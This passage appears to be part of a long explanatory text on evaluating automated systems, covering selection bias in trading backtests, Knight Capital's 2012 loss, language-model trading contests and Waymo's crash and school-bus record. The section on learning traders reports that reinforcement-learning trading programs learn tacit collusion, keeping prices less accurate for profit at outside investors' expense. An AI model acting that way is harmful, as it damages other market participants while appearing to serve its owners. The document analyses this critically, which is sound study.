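| Worthless strategies tried | a | b | Expected best annual ratio, one year of data | Same, five years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.29 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* suggests that true annual Sharpe ratios are unlikely to be much above 2.5. A developer who tests 100 useless ideas on a year of prices can expect the best backtest to reach about that ratio by chance. With 1,000 useless ideas, the best ratio should be about 3.3, higher than almost any honest result.

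Bailey and colleagues also showed the effect on simulated data. They generated 1,000 random daily prices, about four years' worth, and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules. The rules differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test applied to this rule alone gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern.

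### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this kind of selection, which also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It replaces the usual comparison with zero by a comparison with the ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach. That hurdle is

SR₀ = √V × (a + 0.577 × b),

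where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) ).

SR is the observed ratio per period and T is the number of periods. Skewness is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more common. For a strategy above the hurdle, negative skewness and high kurtosis both lower the DSR, because they make the observed ratio less reliable.

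Suppose the best of 100 strategies has normally distributed returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 on one year of daily data, or 0.157 a day. It scores 99% against a hurdle of zero, but just under 50% against the hurdle for 100 trials, which is about 0.16 a day.

A DSR of 95% means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio only equalled the hurdle would do worse than this one 95% of the time. It doesn't mean the strategy has a 95% chance of being good. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this confusion as one of five common mistakes in using the ratio.

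The correction can be severe. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a rule that bets on the relationship between PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 42%, so it could easily have been the luckiest of 901 worthless rules. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had run 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of returns. This put the hurdle for one of them at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above anything the strategies achieved.

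All of this depends on knowing N, the number of strategies tried, which developers seldom report. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) addresses this problem for strategies that language models propose by running every candidate through the same evaluation program, which records it, so nobody can quietly drop the failures. But even a complete record omits what other people have tried on the same prices. A language model may also have read about strategies that did well in the test period, which a count of its own trials would not reveal. Goodhart's law applies here, but unusually, one can calculate how much N attempts to raise the score will inflate it.

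### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Investors calculate these statistics after the trades, so the statistics can't stop a system that is losing money now. Stopping it requires limits inside the software. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, lacked some of the necessary limits and lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

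The software had the narrow job of taking customers' "parent" orders and sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until each parent order was filled. An old function called Power Peg had once done this, with a counter that stopped it when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

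On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

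The software had filled the customers' orders, so a score that counted only filled orders would have shown nothing wrong. According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced the limit. Staff had to watch the main risk monitor, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

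Knight thereby breached Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

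In this case the regulator required a limit and let the firm choose its value. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. After the 2012 loss, the SEC made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls.

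Knight's loss also understates the damage. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones, but Knight's return and drawdown don't include these effects.

### Learning traders that hold back

Trading systems may also harm a market while doing exactly what their owners want. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found in simulations that learning programs can learn to earn cartel-like profits without any agreement, communication or intent.

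They first built a theoretical model and then replaced its speculators with programs that learn from reward. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a trading game that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. A few speculators have private information about what an asset is worth, and other people trade for unrelated reasons, which economists call noise. The price responds to everyone's combined orders, so a large order from an informed speculator reveals some of the information and moves the price against that speculator.

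The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how valuable each possible order is in each situation and revises it after every round. In Dou and colleagues' notation, speculator i in situation s looks for the order x that achieves

Vᵢ(s) = max { E[uᵢ | s, x] + ρ × E[Vᵢ(s′) | s, x] },

where uᵢ is the profit in this round, s′ is the next situation and ρ is the weight on future profits.

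A simplified example shows what the speculators can gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its market price, only two traders know this, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1 for both.

| Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each | Mispricing left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (each does the best it can against the other) | $8 | $16,000 | $4 |
| 3,000 (both hold back) | $6 | $18,000 | $6 |

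Both traders earn more when both hold back, but each can earn more still by cheating. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other stays at 3,000, the first makes $20,250 and the second $13,500. Ordinary economic reasoning therefore suggests that they will stop holding back unless something keeps them from cheating.

Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that sustain collusion between trading programs. In the first, a "price-trigger strategy", the programs trade cautiously as long as prices stay close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price moves too far, they switch to aggressive trading, which cuts everyone's profits for a time and makes cheating unprofitable. They report that this mechanism arises when there is little noise and there are very many investors who don't respond to information. With little noise, a suspicious price movement is a fairly reliable sign that somebody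 cheated.

The second mechanism, "over-pruning bias", arises under different conditions and involves no punishment. A program tries a large order, loses money because of noise, and rates large orders as bad. It then stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. A lucky result does less lasting damage, because the program repeats the order and corrects its estimate. When all the programs learn with this bias, they end up trading too little, and each benefits from the others' mistake.

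Either way, the speculators earn more than they would under competition, while prices reflect less of what they know, so other investors trade at less accurate prices. Each program would score better on return and probably on Sharpe ratio, so a buyer who tested one program at a time would have no reason to reject it. Unlike the warehouse robots that crowded into one aisle, the speculators do well together, at the expense of people outside the group.

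The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the paper itself denies there was one. He has a point about the legal meaning, since a regulator who had to prove an agreement would find none. But the economic harm in the model comes from the restrained trading, whatever one calls it. A bigger doubt is whether programs would restrain their trading outside a simulation, where traders use many methods, new competitors arrive and conditions may change before the programs finish learning.

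### Language models with real money

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with in a 17-day contest called Alpha Arena. *Zero alpha*, an independent analysis, describes the models as trading six crypto assets, with a decision every three minutes. All six models had the same prompt and harness and received only numerical market data. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

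| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian reported in *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* that GPT-5 lost more than 62%. Despite the thousands of decision points, the leaders rarely traded. Five days into the contest, ShiZhen AI (2025), in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, counted 22 trades by Qwen, seven of them profitable, and nine trades by DeepSeek.

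The ranking is no evidence that Qwen trades better than the others. Over 17 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is √(365/17), or about 4.6. The best of six normal draws averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of six traders with no skill would be expected to show an annual ratio of nearly 6. If their accounts had a daily standard deviation of 4.3%, the winner would typically gain about 22%. The real accounts may well have been more volatile. AIgazine put the gain of DeepSeek, the runner-up, at 125% after nine days. If that figure is right, DeepSeek then lost more than half of its account in about a week.

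The losses are somewhat more informative. The six accounts together shrank by about 30%, and trading costs reduce every account. An investor with a drawdown limit of, say, 20% would have had to reject at least four of the six models, and probably DeepSeek as well, even without knowing which of them had been unlucky.

Nof1 then ran four contests in stocks with eight models over two weeks. Grok 4.20, an unreleased version, came first with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four (ForkLog, 2025). According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the capital. It quotes Nof1's founder as saying that simply giving a language model money to trade with is "not a thing yet". If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, some model would have made money in all four contests about once in 300 tries. But this calculation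 treats the contests as independent, and they covered the same two weeks. A model that happened to favour the right stocks could make money in all of them for the same reason, so they are closer to one test than to four.

Academic contests have included more models and more kinds of software. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models in live markets and cautions that high scores on fixed tests don't necessarily carry over to live trading. With that many entrants, even a long contest is weak evidence of the winner's skill. If all 21 models had no skill, the contest would have to last about three and a half years before the best one's expected annual Sharpe ratio fell to 1.

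*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs, each with several language models, and found that the choice of design affected the results more than the choice of model. The designs differed in risk appetite and use of memory, among other things. Nof1 likewise found, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, that small changes to the prompt altered the models' behaviour. A ranking of models therefore partly measures how well each one suits the organisers' harness. Researchers cannot check this by repeating the test with other prompts, as they could with a simulated shop, because nobody can rerun the same 17 days of a live market.

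### Why the task won't stay fixed

A backtest replays old prices and assumes that the system's own orders would not have changed them. This assumption is reasonable for someone who trades a few hundred shares but poor for a large fund. Profitable trades also attract competitors. If five traders instead of two competed for the $12 gap, each would buy 2,000 shares and make $4,000 instead of $16,000, even though none had become less skilful. Amazon's stowing robot doesn't have this problem, because books don't get harder to shelve when a rival learns the task.

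Operating conditions are also harder to enforce in a market. Amazon can keep liquids away from its robot, and a car company can leave its cars parked when it snows. The PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study excluded the COVID-19 period when calculating its deflated ratio, which is defensible for studying normal times. But an investor who wants to avoid abnormal times has to recognise them as they begin and then find a buyer for her holdings.

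When conditions reverse, choosing the system with the best record can be worse than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose cumulative gains drift back towards a long-run level, with half of any deviation disappearing in about 138 observations. The better a strategy had done in the first half of the data, the worse it tended to do in the second. The researchers mention crowded trades, economic cycles and bursting bubbles as causes of such reversals in real markets.

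Four years of returns may be enough to distinguish a good system from a lucky one, but by then the system, its competitors and the market's rules may all have changed. When Nof1 began its stock contests, only weeks after its first contest ended, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 had replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

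## Self-driving crash rates compared with human drivers

Unlike a market, driving gives testers a very large number of similar trials and a record of how people perform on the same streets. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Both the company and outside researchers compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

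Comparing the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers is probably the strongest case for an operational definition of intelligence, although it covers only part of driving. Crashes per mile measure the safety part of the full definition but not journey time, which was Molina's measure for a self-driving car. A taxi that took an hour to cross town without crashing would therefore get a perfect score.

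### Automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels in its standard J3016. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains Levels 2 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but somebody in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, needs no human driver as long as it stays within its conditions. A Level 5 car would drive without human input in all conditions, but none exists. The levels describe who has to be ready to drive, not how well the car drives, so a car that can drive itself on only one quiet street is still Level 4.

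Those conditions, which can include the area, road types, speed and weather, are the operational design domain, the D of the full definition. An operator can lower its crash rate by keeping to easy roads, but comparing it with the human crash rate on the same roads removes most of that advantage, because people crash less there too. The comparison still doesn't measure performance outside the domain. For example, none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so its record doesn't show how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

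### How to build the comparison

Raw crash counts can mislead because test cars and human drivers are subject to different reporting rules. In 2017, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* calculated that test cars drove 42,017 miles per crash, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars, which would imply that the test cars crashed about twelve times as often. But California made companies report damage of any amount, while people generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes.

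Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that studies road safety, later measured the effect of this difference in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to the earlier crashes, the twelvefold gap would shrink to less than threefold.

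Waymo avoids the problem by focusing on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or kill or seriously injure someone, which both kinds of record capture fairly well. It counts these crashes regardless of fault. Data on its own crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required from operators since 2021. Data on human drivers' crashes come from state police records, and their mileage comes from official estimates.

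Police records also miss about 32% of injury crashes, by NHTSA's estimate, so Waymo assumes that 100 happened for every 68 recorded. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury.

The analysts also match the places. They drop freeways from the human data, keep only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and then weight each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. The city average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre should instead face a benchmark of

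0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.

A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look worse than people against the first number and better against the second.

Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash involving two vehicles, and the human total includes both vehicles' miles, but when a Waymo hits another car, the company's total includes only the Waymo's miles. Analysts therefore have to count crashed vehicles for both humans and Waymo. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

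### Results through June 2026

Waymo (2026) announced its latest results on 24 September. The rates are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes fewer than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The first row is based on very few crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 serious crashes, and they were in 55 fewer, which leaves three. That count could easily have been one or six by chance. A 95% Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that are plausible given a count of three, which is 0.6 to 8.8. An average of 0.6 would produce three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even 8.8 crashes would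 be 85% below the expected 58, so the reduction is large wherever in the interval the true average lies.

Individual cities give weaker evidence. The published rates imply that two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

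The injury figures are much firmer, with roughly 180 crashes against more than 1,000 expected at the human rate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, but the reduction is still 74%, compared with 82% with the correction.

Nearly half of the difference in injury crashes comes from junctions, where Waymo's cars were in 15 such crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. This may be because a car can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind. In Teoh and colleagues' data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often.

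### Limits of Waymo's own analysis

Waymo chose the outcomes and the benchmark and did the calculations, but it publishes its mileage by area and the identification number of each crash report, so others can repeat the count. They have to trust Waymo's mileage figures because no national rule requires operators to report mileage.

Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes, 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions (95% interval 87% to 99%), and no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse. Peer reviewers assessed the method, but the result is not independent because the study came from Waymo's own research programme.

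Waymo's crash count excludes crashes that involve no contact with its car, such as when the car brakes sharply and two vehicles behind it hit each other. Waymo leaves these out because police records also omit vehicles that made no contact. This treats driverless cars and human drivers alike, but it could hide a difference if driverless cars surprise other drivers more often than people do. A crash rate also leaves out misconduct that doesn't end in a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

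A serious crash counts only if a police report confirms the injury, and Waymo marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The total is only three, so confirming five more such cases would raise it to eight and lower the reduction from 95% to 86%.

The benchmark covers surface streets only. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and it paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle road works, according to *Data*, an article on the news site Tucson.com. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so the analysts can't adjust for the time of day. This probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison, because crash rates are higher late at night and taxis do a lot of driving then.

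Finally, many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, so the good record of older versions could mask a worse new one for some time. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about each. It approves new versions through a separate internal review and doesn't use the crash comparison to decide what is safe enough. Waymo therefore sets its own threshold for putting a car on the road, and the comparison with human drivers is only a check on that decision afterwards.

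### Independent checks

Teoh and colleagues started from 977 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or didn't involve a real crash. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining case to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but they included every "maybe", which raised Waymo's rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have put it 88% below the human rate.

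The estimated self-driving crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is unreliable because it is based on two crashes. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there.

Part of the gap arises because the 35% figure covers all reportable crashes, including those with only property damage. The human benchmarks also differ. The IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure averages over a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. The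 benchmarks also cover different years. With the same correction applied to the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is about 64% lower than the human rate, compared with 90% lower under Waymo's own benchmark.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo carried out a study that counted claims by other parties over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles alone can't explain its advantage. Claims also give some indication of who was responsible,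 which Waymo's crash counts leave out by design. However, the study isn't fully independent because Waymo was involved.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a car that beats this average isn't necessarily safe, and that it is equally legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis has good reason to care about the average, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend needs to know how the car compares with a careful driver.

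Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared self-driving cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers and found that cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers. The study had only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

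Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which lowers the injury rate even if they drive no better. Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. Waymo points out that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That reply is convincing for injuries as a whole, but empty seats may still explain part of the fall in serious injuries.

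### Deaths

Rare events need far more miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more often than people do. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a fleet that was only as good as people should have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

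n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly this far, but the calculation requires that there be no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to December 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. *Data* describes another death, in September 2025, after a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing car hit him and drove off. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but a measure that ignores fault counts both. With two deaths, the same test requires about 580 million miles.

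The national rate is also a poor match, because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. On surface streets in the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If the two above are the only ones, a fleet of average human drivers would have been in two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

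Waymo simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software doesn't make those drivers' mistakes, but a simulation of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only a machine would cause.

### Why disengagement counts were a poor measure

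Early years of testing produced too few crashes to measure much. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of the Californian reports, covered twelve crashes, all at low speed near junctions, and found the self-driving car at fault in one. Disengagements, in which the test driver takes over or the software hands back control, were far more common. California made companies report the number every year, and journalists and investors then ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

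The number depended as much on the test driver's caution as on the car. The software looked worse if a nervous driver took over at every cyclist, and better if the driver waited too long, at least until something went wrong. A company could also improve its score by testing on empty roads or avoiding the difficult situations it could learn most from. Goodhart's law applies here because the easiest way to raise the number was to make testing less useful and possibly more dangerous.

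The count of disengagements also doesn't distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those that didn't. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) dealt with this by simulating what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over, and counting the simulated collisions along with the real ones. Cars without a driver have no disengagements in this sense, because nobody is there to take over.

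### What other companies publish

Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators release little or no mileage data. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported 53 of the 736 crashes in their sample, ten of them possibly serious enough for a police report. It is impossible to tell whether that is a good record without knowing how many miles Zoox's vehicles drove.

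For years, Tesla has published the miles its customers drive per crash with its driver-assistance software on. The software is Level 2, which means the driver has to supervise it, so the figure measures the software and the driver together and can't show how often the software would crash alone.

The mix of crash types can be compared without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines this mix across every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's. If a fleet avoids junction crashes especially well, they will make up a smaller share of its total. But the mix doesn't show how often a fleet crashes overall, because a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often would have the same mix.

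In the IIHS sample, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that might have merited a police report, and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

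## What crash rates leave out in self-driving

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. None of the cars hit anyone, so the violations did not affect the company's crash rates.

### Stopping for school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal regulator, learned of this from the news media and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA had only one report, but Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

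Cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's lawyers described the incident in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

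Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software has a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the bus still had its stop arm out.

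Under the full definition, the safety constraint failed because the software could trade off the duty to stay put against the duty to keep traffic moving. Each rule was reasonable by itself, and the old version had applied both without this problem.

The cars' sensors recorded these events, but people had to recognise them as violations. Waymo's monitoring staff found a first case from 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events traced the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a fix before the next regular update, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) whether Waymo had stopped running its cars during school hours, whether it had a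 fix and whether it would file a recall.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. The recall changed nothing in the cars, because all of them already had the new software, but it put the defect and the claimed repair on the public record, where the regulator could compare them.

### Whether the repair worked

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Those five alone don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it on 14 November, when the last of them occurred. The later violations are harder to explain. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists new ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

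The defect behind Waymo's recall was probably not the only cause of the violations. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, fewer than Austin alone had counted by then. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations in a count that begins in May 2025, three months before the faulty release, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

The violation of 12 January also involved a human mistake, according to a preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them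 before the Waymo did.

A test of the car's software alone might well have passed it here, since the software stopped, sent a question to remote staff and followed the answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the system more broadly, to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving, and asks Waymo how its remote staff decide that a car may proceed.

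On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency said it had identified a large number of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed.

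Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it didn't end the problem, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty version was in use for about 13 weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and another 50 weeks passed before the query opened. If all the incidents happened in those 63 weeks, most would fall after the fix even at a weekly rate only a little over a quarter of the earlier one. School holidays and changes in the fleet's mileage complicate this calculation, and NHTSA's notice contains no totals.

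Waymo's reply has its own weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the offence and pursue it. In a district without cameras on its buses, few violations would lead to a citation. NHTSA asked for every alleged case in which a car passed a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, whether or not anybody issued a citation.

### The law or the average driver

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that, after the update, Waymo said it believed its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety board had also looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. Waymo uses the same comparison with human drivers for crashes. The school district wanted a guarantee that the cars would comply with the law, which allows no violations. A fleet that illegally passed buses half as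 often as people do would meet Waymo's standard but not the district's.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, conceded to Fox 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations were few compared with the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. He was in effect treating Waymo's fleet as one driver with 24 violations, since its cars run the same software.

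The comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. A driver who meets one stopped school bus on each of 180 school days a year, and illegally passes one in every 1,000, would commit her first offence after about five and a half years, on average, and might never get a second citation. A fleet with the same failure rate that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would average one offence a week. The fair measure is violations per encounter, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

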